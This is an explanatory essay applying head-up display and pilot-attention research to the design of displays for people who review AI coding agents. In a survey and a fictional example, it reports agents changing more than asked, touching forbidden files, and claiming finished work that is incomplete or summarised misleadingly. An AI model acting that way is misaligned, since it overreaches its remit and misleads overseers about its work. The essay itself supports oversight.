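# Designing Displays for People Who Supervise AI: Lessons and Limits of Head-Up Display Research

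## Head-up displays and the job of supervising an AI

A head-up display (HUD) is a transparent display that shows information over the user's forward view. In an aircraft, it lets the pilot read airspeed, altitude and similar data while looking out at the runway. Engineers built the first HUDs for military aircraft, and carmakers later adopted the idea for drivers. Psychologists have studied pilots and drivers using HUDs for more than forty years, and have found that a HUD can improve control of the vehicle but can also lead people to miss unexpected events in plain view.

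People who supervise AI systems work with a similar arrangement. An AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps with little direction) delivers its work with an account of it, such as a summary, highlighted lines or a score. The person checking the work has to take in both. Designers of these displays can borrow from the research on pilots and drivers if the situations are alike in the ways that matter.

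### What a head-up display replaced

*Head-Up Displays* (Korentsides, StClair and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic device as a display unit and a semi-transparent mirror in front of the pilot. The mirror reflects the display's image into the pilot's eyes and lets the outside view through. The optics make the light rays parallel, so the image is in focus when the pilot looks into the distance.

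The figures, lines and text on the display are its symbology. ALPA Japan's *Head Up Display HUD and Vision Systems*, a position paper from a pilots' association, lists what the symbology should show: airspeed, altitude, heading, vertical speed, pitch and bank, the status of systems such as the autopilot, and warnings. Most symbols stay in one place on the glass. Others line up with objects outside and move with them, such as an outline over the edges of the real runway. Researchers call these symbols conformal or scene-linked.

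*Human Factors Aspects of Using Head Up Displays in Automobiles* (Gish and Staplin, 1995) traces the idea of projecting instruments over the outside view to Paul Fitts in 1946, and says head-up displays (HUDs) were first manufactured for military aircraft in 1960. Korentsides and colleagues date the first HUDs to the late 1950s and trace them to aircraft gunsights.

Before that, pilots had only head-down displays, which are instruments on a panel below the windscreen. McCann and Foyle (1995), in *Scene-linked Symbology to Improve Situation Awareness*, call the instrument panel the near domain and the scene outside the far domain. A pilot using a head-down panel cannot see both at once and has to alternate between them. Each switch requires the pilot to move the eyes and head and refocus. While looking at one domain, the pilot does not see a sudden event in the other. A HUD puts both in the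 same field of view, with the displayed information as the near domain and the world behind it as the far domain.

Simulator studies show part of the benefit. Foyle, Dowell and Hooey (2001), in *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology*, had 32 people fly over a winding line of ground markers while holding an altitude of 100 feet against simulated gusts. Participants held altitude better with a digital readout over the scene than without one, but in one position the readout made them follow the path less closely. Because the study compared having the readout with having none, it shows the value of displaying the altitude but provides little evidence about whether a HUD is better than an instrument panel.

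The main argument for HUDs in cars was that drivers would spend more time with their eyes on the road. General Motors sold the first production car with a HUD, a Cutlass Supreme, in 1988, and by 2022 about 30 brands offered one. Gish and Staplin found studies in which drivers responded between a quarter of a second and a full second sooner with a HUD than with a dashboard display. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels 22 to 88 feet in that time. They also expected older drivers to gain most, because a HUD image appears farther away than a dashboard, so the eyes refocus less. But they saw no robust evidence of an advantage large enough to matter in ordinary driving, and suspected that the gains depended on light workload and simple displays. Korentsides and colleagues cite studies with better results, including quicker responses to urgent events and fewer glances away from the road.

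### What AI overseers do now

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. It requires one or more people, called overseers here, to monitor the system's operation and output and to intervene when necessary. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient does this in real time. Gaube and colleagues also count slower work as oversight, such as that of a designer who watches for a decline in accuracy over many patients, or a compliance officer who orders retraining based on patient reports. HUD research applies mostly to work like the radiologist's, where someone has to notice a fault in the case at hand.

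Much of the recent evidence about how people supervise AI day to day comes from software development, where people already spend long hours with agents. Anthropic says people use its coding agent, Claude Code, for an average of 20 hours a week. These developers do at least three different jobs.

People who supervise coding agents review the code after the agent has written it. They also approve the agent's actions, which is a separate job because code review doesn't show everything the agent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent can run a command or read a password file without leaving any trace in the code it delivers.

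Supervisors usually approve an agent's actions by answering prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent asked by default before running a command or modifying a file, and over time people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. The company calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the prompts. This figure is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic concedes, and a careful reader would approve nearly all of those too. Anthropic has still acted on it by making the default on several plans a mode in which the agent works for longer stretches without asking. In the company's own measurements, this mode did as well as manual review or better.

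That leaves more of the third job, watching agents while they run and stopping them when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic analysis that found experienced users moving toward this job, letting more actions through automatically and interrupting more often. With several agents at work, the overseer may need a dashboard, a screen that lists what each one is doing. Some developers hand part of the watching to other agents, and then read one agent's account of another agent's work. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), one developer had agents look out for any agent that was "hung or stuck in place", and others read code only after several rounds of review by agents, because "agents and humans catch different types of errors".

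A display can cover only part of the job of supervising an AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan its task, well before it has any output to display.

### What Article 14 requires, and when

In the European Union, human oversight will be a legal requirement for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current official text, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

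- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The article doesn't prescribe a layout or set the share of errors that an overseer has to catch. A provider could supply a stop button and an explanation panel without finding out whether anyone notices a bad output in time to use them.

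None of this applies yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union published an amending law that moved it. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* summarises these as including employment, education, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. For AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, such as a safety component, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by its date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Ordinary code review is not on the Forum's list, so Article 14 serves most software teams more as a checklist than as a legal obligation.

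### One reviewer and 200 changes

In a fictional example, one reviewer at a software company supervises three coding agents. In a week, the agents deliver 200 changes to the company's code, 4 of which are seriously flawed. For each change, the reviewer sees the agent's summary, the lines added and removed, the test results and a risk score. The summary of one flawed change reads "tidy up the login code", but the change removes the check that locks an account after repeated wrong passwords. The tests pass because none of them covers the lock.

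This case is invented, and its numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic, not to estimate anything about real agents. It shows why this kind of supervision is hard to judge. A reviewer who did nothing else in a 40-hour week would have 12 minutes for each change. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right about 196 of the 200 changes, or 98%, but would let through all four flawed ones. The miss rate, the share of errors the reviewer fails to notice, is more useful than overall accuracy. A reviewer who stops three of the four flawed changes has a miss rate of 25%, even if 199 of the 200 decisions are correct.

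### Matching the parts

In HUD terms, the AI's account of its work is the near domain and the work itself is the far domain. The parts of the two settings correspond as follows.

| Pilot or driver | Reviewer of coding agents |
|---|---|
| Symbology: speed, altitude, warnings | Summary, highlights, risk score, warnings |
| The outside scene: runway, road, traffic | The code underneath |
| A conformal symbol, such as a runway outline | A highlight on the very lines it concerns |
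| A head-down display | A summary or score on a separate page |
| An unexpected aircraft on the runway | The deleted account lock |

For a caseworker, the far domain is the case file, and for an auditor, it is the financial records. The radiology tool that Gaube and colleagues use as an example comes closest to an actual HUD, since it marks suspect regions on a head scan and adds a probability of bleeding. Approval prompts fit the distinction between near and far domains less neatly, because the near domain is the agent's request and the far domain is the command's effect on the computer, which the overseer may be unable to see in advance.

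According to Gish and Staplin, displays inside the cockpit are typically a pilot's primary source of information, and trained pilots can fly on instruments alone in poor visibility. Drivers always depend first on the road. With the same screen, a code reviewer could work like a driver, reading the code with the summary as an aid, or like a pilot, reading the summary and opening the code only when something seems odd.

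So far the pairing is only a hypothesis. The test of it comes later, design decision by design decision, and so do its limits.

### Weiser's objection and Litt's proposal

In October 1992 Mark Weiser, who headed the computer science laboratory at Xerox PARC, gave a talk that used a cockpit example to argue against the idea that a computer should act as a personal assistant. *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?* (Weiser, 1992) compares two ways to help a pilot. One is "like a co-pilot", which watches the aircraft's systems, offers advice and answers questions. The other is "like a simpler, better airplane", whose controls, displays and windows leave the pilot better able to act. If a collision threatens, the copilot tells the pilot to go right and down. In the better airplane, a background presentation of the surrounding airspace has kept the pilot aware of other traffic all along,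 and Weiser thought a collision would then be about as likely as walking into a wall.

The example reflects Weiser's general view of tools. Weiser (1993) argued in *The World is not a Desktop* that a good tool does not intrude on its user's consciousness. Someone wearing eyeglasses, for instance, looks at the world, not at the glasses. Weiser did grant in the 1992 slides that an agent is the better model for some things, such as filtering information, and that the alternative is harder to build.

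The slides never mention HUDs. Geoffrey Litt, who writes about software design, made that connection in *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs* (Litt, 2025). Litt argues that the HUD illustrates what Weiser was after, because the pilot does not converse with it. Instead, "you just become naturally aware of more things". Litt's everyday example is the spellchecker, which underlines a misspelt word in red without starting a conversation. In programming, someone with a bug can ask an agent to fix it, or can have the AI build a custom debugger that shows how the program behaves as it runs. Litt sometimes found the debugger more powerful, since it also revealed other problems.

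The two examples differ in who makes the judgement, which matters for oversight. A red underline places the software's judgement on top of the text, while a debugger lets the person inspect the far domain itself and judge it. Our reviewer could use either a mark on suspicious lines or a view of what the login page now does after ten wrong passwords.

Litt accepts that routine, predictable work may suit delegation rather than a HUD, much as pilots leave straight and level flight to the autopilot. But a pilot who has to land in the Hudson River after a bird strike takes manual control and needs good instruments. Litt offers this as an intuition and admits that the choice is tricky. It is even harder for the reviewer, because the four flawed changes look like routine ones.

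Both arguments assume that people become aware of information that is in view, and neither Weiser nor Litt deals with events that people miss. A simple spellchecker leaves "form" unmarked where the writer meant "from", and Litt does not discuss whether people who rely on the underlines still proofread for such errors. Experimenters had already tested something close to Weiser's pilot example. McCann and Foyle describe a study from 1980, twelve years before Weiser's talk, in which another aircraft moved onto the runway while pilots were landing a simulator with a HUD.

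## How head-up displays lead people to miss unexpected events

Most later research on missed events builds on *Cognitive Issues in Head-Up Displays* (Fischer, Haines and Price, 1980), in which eight airline pilots flew a Boeing 727 simulator towards a runway in low visibility, turbulence and wind shear. Each pilot made 18 approaches with a HUD and 13 with conventional instruments. On some approaches, the experimenters shifted the HUD's symbols out of line with the runway, bent the radio beam that guides an aircraft towards it, or put a large jet on the runway.

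With the HUD, pilots took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond to the jet, and two of them never saw it. With conventional instruments they took 1.75 seconds. Yet the same pilots kept closer to the correct path with the HUD in every condition.

This result comes from very few approaches. Long (1994), in *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention*, reports that an experimenter pointed out the jet to two of the pilots, which left four usable approaches with the HUD and two without. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, note that the 1980 report gave no statistical test of the difference.

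The comparison was also uneven, because pilots with conventional instruments had a reason to look at the runway sooner. Late in the approach, their best guidance came from the view outside, while the HUD was the most accurate guide for the pilots who had it. *Head-up transition behavior of pilots with and without head-up display* describes what appear to be the same flights, and reports that all but one of the pilots kept flying with the display after coming out of the cloud.

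The HUD didn't always hold the pilots' attention. When the runway appeared to one side of where the instruments had led them to expect it, seven of the eight abandoned the HUD, looked out and corrected their course. A misplaced runway is evidently harder to overlook than a jet on the runway. In a similar test from 1985, which Sanford, Foyle and colleagues (1993) describe in *Head-Up Displays: Effect of Information Location*, six of eight pilots using a HUD failed to see the jet.

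### Attentional tunnelling and its neighbours

What happened to these pilots is usually called attentional tunnelling. It means keeping attention on one channel, task or hypothesis for longer than is optimal, given the expected consequences of neglecting the others. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who has worked on much of this research, set out the idea in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (2005) and returned to it with Amy Alexander in 2009. Wickens lists four conditions that can produce tunnelling: a HUD, a compelling three-dimensional display, a fault that needs fixing, and complacency about automation.

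Whether someone is tunnelling depends as much on the consequences of neglecting other things as on how long they focus on one. A pilot in thick cloud who watches the instruments for a long while is not tunnelling, because there is nothing to see outside. An airliner crew was tunnelling over the Everglades in 1972 when they became so absorbed in a landing-gear light that they did not notice the autopilot was no longer holding their altitude, and the aircraft crashed.

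Inattentional blindness is a failure to notice something visible, even while looking at it, because attention is on something else. In a 1975 experiment that Long describes, Neisser and Becklen laid videos of two games over each other on one screen. People who followed one game did very poorly at detecting even conspicuous events in the other. Tunnelling can cause this blindness, but it can also keep people from looking at the right place at all.

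In change blindness, people see a scene but fail to notice that something in it has changed. In *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, Iani and Wickens (2007) had pilots fly a simulator with a map on which a storm changed direction too slowly for anyone to see it turn. Pilots could notice the change only by comparing the map with their memory of it. None of the ten pilots who had a standard display and no spoken warning noticed the change.

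Automation complacency means checking a system too little because it is usually right. In *Display Compellingness*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Wickens and Yeh (2018) quote a pilot's safety report that comes close to describing it. The pilot had "blindly followed the graphic display instead of confirming on the approach plate", the chart that gave the correct direction to turn. Wickens and Yeh use the report as an example of relying too much on a portable display.

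The reviewer could miss the deleted account lock in any of these ways. They might spend too long on the summary and too little on the code, or scroll past the deleted lines while thinking about something else. If the agent revised the change after a first review, the reviewer might not notice what was different. Or they might skip the code because the last fifty changes were fine. The records would look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, making the deleted lines easier to see would not help a reviewer who never opens the code.

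### Repeating the runway test under better control

The 1980 study compared a HUD with instruments that differed from it in position, format and apparent distance, any of which could have caused the delay. In 1991, Larish and Wickens showed the same instruments either over the scene or below it, keeping format and optical distance constant. According to Long, participants responded faster to an expected warning light when the instruments were head-up, but more slowly to an unexpected wind-shear warning and to an aircraft on the runway.

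A 1993 follow-up in a more realistic simulator was inconclusive. Pilots took an average of 22.47 seconds to respond to the aircraft on the runway when using the head-up display and 16.25 seconds when using the head-down display, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The responses were so slow that Long suspected the pilots had found the situation ambiguous.

Long then ran a larger test as a master's thesis, with Wickens as adviser. The 32 pilots had between 70 and 4,250 hours of flying experience. They viewed a three-metre-wide screen that showed both the outside scene and the instruments. For half of each pilot's approaches, the instruments lay over the scene, and for the other half they were in a dark area below it, where an instrument panel would be. The instruments' format and distance from the pilot were the same in both positions. Half the pilots had a conformal runway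 symbol, and the other half had a conventional course needle.

Each pilot flew 36 approaches over two days. The weather varied, so the pilots couldn't predict when or whether the runway would come into view. On the last approach, a wide-body jet taxied onto the runway. Long measured the time from when the pilot's aircraft came out of the cloud to when the pilot applied full power and raised the nose to climb away.

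Pilots with head-up instruments took longer to respond, and this time the difference was statistically reliable. The comparison included only 25 pilots because Long excluded seven. One had taken part in the 1991 experiment and was not surprised. The other six said they had seen the jet but waited before climbing away, typically to see whether it would take off in time for them to land behind it. Excluding these six makes sense because they chose to wait, but it relies on what they said afterwards. The experiment also measured delay, so it doesn't show how many pilots would have missed the jet altogether.

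The other results mostly favored the HUD. While still in cloud, pilots held their path better with the instruments head-up. Once the runway was in view, only the pilots with the conformal symbol kept this advantage, and all the pilots held their airspeed less accurately with the instruments head-up. Of the 32 pilots, 27 preferred the head-up position, so asking them which display they liked would not have revealed the slower response to the jet.

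Long also reports contrary evidence. Richard Newman, a consultant, described a test in a Beechcraft King Air in which the pilot had a HUD and the copilot did not. The pilots noticed an obstruction on the runway sooner than the copilots did. The details were proprietary, the crews may have expected an obstruction, and pilots and copilots have different jobs. Still, this is the only one of these comparisons made in an actual aircraft.

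More recent studies have examined helmet-mounted displays, which move with the pilot's head. In *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task*, Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues (2024) tested 18 Dutch military pilots in a simulator. With one hand on the stick, the pilots tried to keep the wings level against disturbances, using a horizon line, while moving their heads to keep a drifting cross inside a circle. The circle was either 30 degrees across, which made aiming almost effortless, or 1.5 degrees across, about the size used for aiming weapons. A third condition had no aiming task.

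Aiming made the pilots worse at keeping the wings level, even with the large circle. They also pushed the stick the wrong way more often, which increased the roll they meant to correct. Partway through each run, the aircraft began a slow, sustained roll to one side. During this roll, six of the 18 pilots pushed the wrong way at least once when they weren't aiming, compared with 11 when aiming with the large circle and 14 with the small one. With the small circle, they let the aircraft roll to 17.9 degrees on average before correcting it, compared with 11.4 degrees without aiming.

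Van der Burg and colleagues interpret this as attentional tunnelling, but ordinary competition between two tasks explains it about as well. The pilots were told to treat both tasks as equally important, so it isn't clear that they gave aiming too much attention. The experiment also had no outside view and no unexpected object to find. It shows that a simple extra task on a see-through display can worsen control of the aircraft, which is a different harm from the one in the runway studies.

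### Two meta-analyses that seem to disagree

The meta-analysis *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays* (Fadden, Wickens and Ververs, 2000) combined the results of studies that compared showing the same information on a head-up display (HUD) and on a head-down display. Wickens and Yeh put the number of studies at 22. The HUD was better for most tasks, but it was worse for holding a course during cruise and for detecting events on final approach, the latter only when the events were entirely unexpected.

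Nine years later, Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 simulator studies to check a computer model of what pilots notice. The studies reported how often pilots missed an unexpected event, such as a radio tower in the flight path, an aircraft on the runway or a warning light on the panel. The researchers separated first-surprise events, the first unexpected event a pilot met in a study, from later unexpected events, which came after the pilot had seen that something could go wrong. They also separated events outside the aircraft from events in the cockpit.

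| Events | Missed with a HUD | Missed without a HUD | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First surprises | 37% | 48% | No |
| Later surprises | 40% | 28% | Yes |
| Outside the aircraft | 36% | 27% | Yes |
| In the cockpit | 46% | 51% | No |

The first two rows of the table and the last two divide the events in different ways. The results for first surprises don't fit the earlier meta-analysis. If the HUD is harmful when events are wholly unexpected, pilots should have missed more first surprises with it than without it. They missed fewer, although the difference could be due to chance.

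Wickens and colleagues suggest that another display may explain this result. Several of the studies without a HUD used a highway in the sky, an instrument-panel display that draws the planned route as a tunnel or a row of boxes for the pilot to fly through. None of the HUD studies had one. Pilots with a highway display look down at it a good deal, and they missed 55% of the first surprises outside the aircraft, against 33% for pilots without one. The 48% no-HUD miss rate in the table includes flights with this display, which may have hidden an increase in misses caused by the HUD.

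This explanation is plausible, and the 55% and 33% figures support it. But it was proposed after the results were known, and the published tables don't repeat the HUD comparison without the highway flights.

The two analyses also differ in method. Fadden and colleagues used studies that each compared head-up with head-down displays. Wickens and colleagues totaled the events and misses across studies that differed in their aircraft, displays and hazards, and some of those studies contributed flights of only one kind. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that they would have taken a more controlled approach if their main aim had been to evaluate HUDs. Fadden and colleagues' analysis is therefore the better guide to what happens when the same information moves into the line of sight.

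The two analyses may also disagree less than they appear to. A "later surprise" in the 2009 analysis could be the failure of a different system from the one that had failed before, which a pilot probably would not have expected. The 2000 analysis might have counted some of these events as unexpected too. Both analyses support the view that HUDs make unexpected events harder to notice. The 2009 analysis found this effect outside the aircraft, where pilots missed nine more events in every hundred with a HUD. The analyses are not fully independent, since Wickens worked on both.

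Wickens and Yeh consider this drawback small and conclude that the advantages of HUDs far outweigh it. They would address it by training pilots rather than changing the design. They are weighing a benefit on every flight against a harm in rare events, and the balance could be different for the reviewer, whose whole job is to catch the rare event.

Pilots without a HUD still missed more than a quarter of the events in every row of the table, so removing the HUD would not solve the problem. Across all conditions, the miss rate was 32%.

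### Attention to one object at a time

Object-based theories of attention may explain why pilots using a HUD miss unexpected events. In these theories, the visual system first sorts a scene into groups, using cues such as shared colour and movement, and attention then goes to one group at a time. HUD symbols are usually all the same bright green, and most stay still while the ground moves past. A pilot would therefore tend to see the symbols as one object and the world as another, even when the two overlap.

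McCann, Foyle and Johnston (1993), in *Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays*, tested this with 20 students and a simple moving picture of a runway with a HUD over it. Each trial began with a three-letter cue, either on the HUD or on the runway. A quarter of a second later, two sets of shapes appeared, one on the HUD and one on the runway, and each set contained either a stop sign or a diamond. The cue "IFR" (instrument flight rules) meant that the student should respond to the shape on the HUD, and "VFR" (visual flight rules) meant that the student should respond to the one on the runway. The student pressed one key for a stop sign and another for a diamond.

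Students responded more slowly when the cue and the target were in different layers, which should not happen if people can take in both layers at once. When the target was on the runway, they responded 148 milliseconds later if the cue had been on the HUD than if it had been on the runway. When the target was on the HUD, a cue on the runway delayed them by 63 milliseconds. The experimenters had kept the distances between cue and target about equal, so the extra time came from switching between layers and not from looking further away.

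The experiment also tested whether people ignore the layer they are not using. The irrelevant shape matched the target on some trials and conflicted with it on others. When the cue and the target were in the same layer, a conflicting shape in the other layer made almost no difference to response times. When students had to switch layers, a conflicting shape slowed them by 33 milliseconds, presumably because it was in the layer they had already attended to.

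These delays are far shorter than the gap of more than two seconds in the 1980 study. McCann and colleagues think the delays would be longer in a cockpit, because the students were not flying anything and knew that half the trials would require a switch. Even so, switching itself probably takes too little time to explain why a pilot responds seconds late. The pilot is more likely late in starting to switch.

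Jarmasz, Herdman and Johannsdottir (2005), in *Object-Based Attention and Cognitive Tunneling*, found that shared movement was enough to make the parts of a display act as one object. The effect worked mainly by suppressing whatever was outside the object people were attending to. It also depended on how people chose to focus, so tunnelling is not purely a reflex. Long mentions a 1983 study that also suggests this, in which people got better at following two overlaid scenes with practice.

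The object-based account does not easily explain the effect of distance. Sanford and colleagues had 14 men follow a path while holding an altitude, the kind of task that Foyle and colleagues later used, and put the altitude readout close to the path, further away or in a far corner. Participants held their altitude equally well with all three positions, but they followed the path less closely when the readout was right beside it. Position should not have mattered if the only problem were that the readout and the path are separate objects, and the closest position should have been best if attention worked like a spotlight that covers one area. Everything was on one monitor, so refocusing the eyes could not have been the cause.

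Sanford and colleagues suggest that when the readout was further away, people had to move their eyes to read it, which kept them switching between the two tasks. Stokes and Wickens had made a similar argument in 1988. Pilots reading a head-down panel know they can't see outside, so they look up at regular intervals, whereas pilots with a HUD are already facing the right way and may let that routine lapse. This helps explain why a HUD would be worse than a panel. The object-based account explains only why pilots with a HUD still have to switch attention, which they also have to do with a panel.

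A rival explanation is that clutter, the symbols drawn over a scene, makes the things behind it harder to pick out. If grouping is the cause, designers should make the symbols blend with the scene, as scene-linked symbols do, whereas symbols that stand out clearly from the scene should help if clutter is the cause. Clutter was Long's preferred explanation. Long also suspected that the runway result might vanish in a real aircraft, where see-through symbols contrast with solid objects. Van der Burg and colleagues added dozens of distracting marks to their helmet display and found no effect on performance, though pilots disliked them. The target was probably easy to follow because it moved unpredictably while the marks stayed fixed to the aircraft or the head. Both explanations may be partly right.

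For a reviewer, the point about routine probably matters more than grouping by colour or movement. No one can read a summary and the code beneath it at once, however the two are displayed, so the reviewer needs something to prompt them to go from one to the other.

### Displays that hold attention

Some displays may attract attention wherever they are placed. Wickens and Yeh define compellingness as a property of a display that attracts attention at the expense of other tasks and displays. The features they consider include realism, movement, colour, a three-dimensional view and a head-up position. Iani and Wickens warn that the idea can become circular if researchers call a display compelling because people neglect other things, then explain that neglect by saying the display is compelling. Researchers can avoid this by naming the features in advance and then testing whether they lead people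 to miss things.

The highway in the sky is the best-studied case. Wickens and Alexander (2009) brought together seven experiments in which pilots flew with either a three-dimensional terrain display and a highway or conventional instruments, both head-down. Occasionally a hazard that wasn't on any of the displays, such as a blimp, appeared outside. Wickens and Yeh report that pilots with the highway typically flew more accurately but missed 52% of these hazards, compared with 28% for pilots with conventional instruments. In the one experiment that tracked eye movements, pilots with the highway also spent more of their time looking at the display. A display can therefore lead people to miss unexpected events even when it is on a separate screen rather than laid over their view of the world.

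Iani and Wickens expected the same result in their storm experiment but found the opposite. Half of their 40 pilots used a highway display and half followed heading and altitude commands. The highway pilots strayed 15 metres from the path on average, and the others strayed 203 metres. After the flight, 60% of the highway pilots said they had noticed the storm change direction, compared with 20% of the others. Although these are self-reports from only 20 pilots per display, the difference is large.

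The result may have occurred because the storm was on a map in the cockpit and watching the weather was part of the pilots' job. The highway made flying easier, which left them more attention for other things they knew they had to watch. The blimp was outside, and the pilots had no cue to look for it.

Looking at a display for longer is not harmful in itself. Wickens and Yeh describe a 2018 study of taxiing in poor visibility, in which captains looked at an electronic map much more when it showed their own aircraft moving, almost as much as they looked outside. Their taxiing got no worse, and they responded just as well when the aircraft's symbol unexpectedly failed. They probably looked at the map more because it was useful.

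A good summary of a code change could have both effects. It could save the reviewer effort and leave more time for the tests and the risk score, which the reviewer already knows to check. But it could also lead the reviewer to miss the deleted account lock, which is unexpected, like the blimp. The deletion is visible in the code, but the summary, "tidy up the login code", doesn't mention it.

### Events that nobody expects

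People respond more slowly to events they think are unlikely, and they may not notice very unlikely ones at all. In the 2009 meta-analysis, pilots missed 50% of first surprises outside the aircraft but only 23% of later ones. Part of this gap comes from the highway displays, which were more common in the studies of first surprises. Without a highway display, pilots missed 33% of first surprises, which is still more than 23%. Inside the cockpit, they missed 41% of both first and later surprises. This result surprised Wickens and colleagues, who suspected that other differences between the studies had masked the effect of expectation.

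Larish and Wickens proposed how low expectation and a HUD could together make an event harder to notice. People need stronger evidence to recognise an event they don't expect, and symbols drawn over the scene slightly weaken that evidence. This hardly matters for an expected event, and having the display in view speeds the response. But when the event is unexpected, the weakened evidence may not be enough. This would explain why the same display made their participants faster to respond to expected events and slower to respond to unexpected ones, though they offered it as a hypothesis and did not test it separately.

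Expectation also limits what researchers can learn from experiments. An event can be truly unexpected only once for each participant, because afterwards they know that the experimenter might put a jet on the runway. Each of Long's pilots flew 36 approaches to produce one observation. Wickens and Yeh give this as a reason why there is so little research on compelling displays, and it explains why the evidence on the most dangerous kind of miss comes from small groups of pilots.

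## Estimating attention and workload before building the display

Each participant can be surprised only once, so a design team can't run a surprise experiment for every layout it considers. Aviation researchers have developed easier ways to estimate, before anyone builds the display, where people will look and how badly two tasks will interfere. The estimates are rough. They are most useful for ruling out poor layouts and deciding which of the others to test.

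### Listing the events and where they would appear

The designer starts by listing the events that the overseer must notice and where each would become visible. For coding agents, developers' reasons for stepping in are a good source of these events. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers and found that 65% had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. About a third had stepped in to stop an agent from running a risky command, and a similar share to stop it from modifying a file it should have left alone. 41% often found that an agent had claimed to be finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

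Suppose our reviewer also has an activity log, which records the commands each agent ran and the files it opened. The list might begin like this:

| Event | Where the reviewer could see it |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes the account lock | The deleted lines in the code change |
| The agent changes more than the task required | The code change, compared with the original request |
| Part of the task is missing | Nowhere directly |
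| A test fails | The test results |
| The agent reads a password file | The activity log |

The right-hand column leaves out the agent's summary because the reviewer can't count on it being complete and accurate. If it were, it would mention most of these events. The reviewer can find missing work only by checking the code against the request, so the display should include the request. The password file shows up only in the log, and just 20% of the developers surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

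The list should also include events that happen before there is any code, such as a plan that misreads the task. *The Work Behind Delegation*, which draws on observations of 19 experienced developers, divides supervision into seven stages and finds that developers concentrate much of their effort in planning.

### Predicting where people will look

The SEEV model estimates how people divide their attention among the parts of a workspace. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, write it as:

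`P(AOI) = s*S – ef*EF + ex*EX + v*V`

P(AOI) is the probability that the person attends to an area of interest, such as an instrument or a pane on a screen. The capital letters stand for properties of the display or its surroundings, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property guides attention.

- Salience (S) is how strongly an event catches the eye, as a flashing warning does.
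- Effort (EF) is the work of moving attention to the area. The formula subtracts it because people look less often at things that are hard to reach.
- Expectancy (EX) is how likely the person thinks they are to see something new there. Modellers use the rate at which events occur in the area as a stand-in.
- Value (V) is the importance of the information, or the cost of missing it.

Gore and colleagues built SEEV into MIDAS, NASA software that simulates a person at work, for example in a cockpit. The salience input ranges from 1 (a change that gets no brighter) to 4 (repeated flashing). Effort is the angle between the current area and the next one, divided by 90 degrees. For expectancy, the analyst chooses none, low, moderate or high, which the software converts to 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1.

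To find an area's value, the analyst multiplies each task's importance by the area's relevance to that task, then adds the results. In one example, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8, and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. An instrument that helps only with speed and heading has a value of 0.08.

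A shorter version of the model, with only expectancy and value, estimates where people ought to look. *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) uses this prescriptive version and calls the full model descriptive. Brightness and distance affect where people look, but not how much the information is worth. *Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) reports that experts come closer to the ideal pattern than less skilled operators do.

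### Scoring the reviewer's four panes

Our reviewer has two tasks: catching serious flaws (importance 0.8) and keeping up with the queue (importance 0.2). The summary has low relevance (1/3) to catching flaws and high relevance (1) to keeping up, so its value is 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.47. The code change has high relevance (1) to catching flaws and none (0) to keeping up, so its value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.8.

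The scores below are for a change that passes its tests. Nothing is flashing, so salience is zero everywhere, and all the weights are 1. The panes are close together on one monitor, so effort here means clicking and reading rather than turning the head, which departs from the NASA method.

| Pane | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Where the reviewer will look (EX + V – EF) | Where the reviewer should look (EX + V) |
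|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent summary | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Code change | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 1.80 |
| Test results | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Activity log | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

The totals are useful only for ranking the panes. The code should get the most attention, but the summary is likely to get more because it takes less effort to read. A designer could direct more attention to the code by making it easier to read, for instance by opening each change at the lines that matter most.

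This result depends heavily on one guess. If the effort of reading the code is low instead of moderate, the code and the summary tie at 1.47. It would be sensible to have two people fill in the table separately and check whether they get the same ranking.

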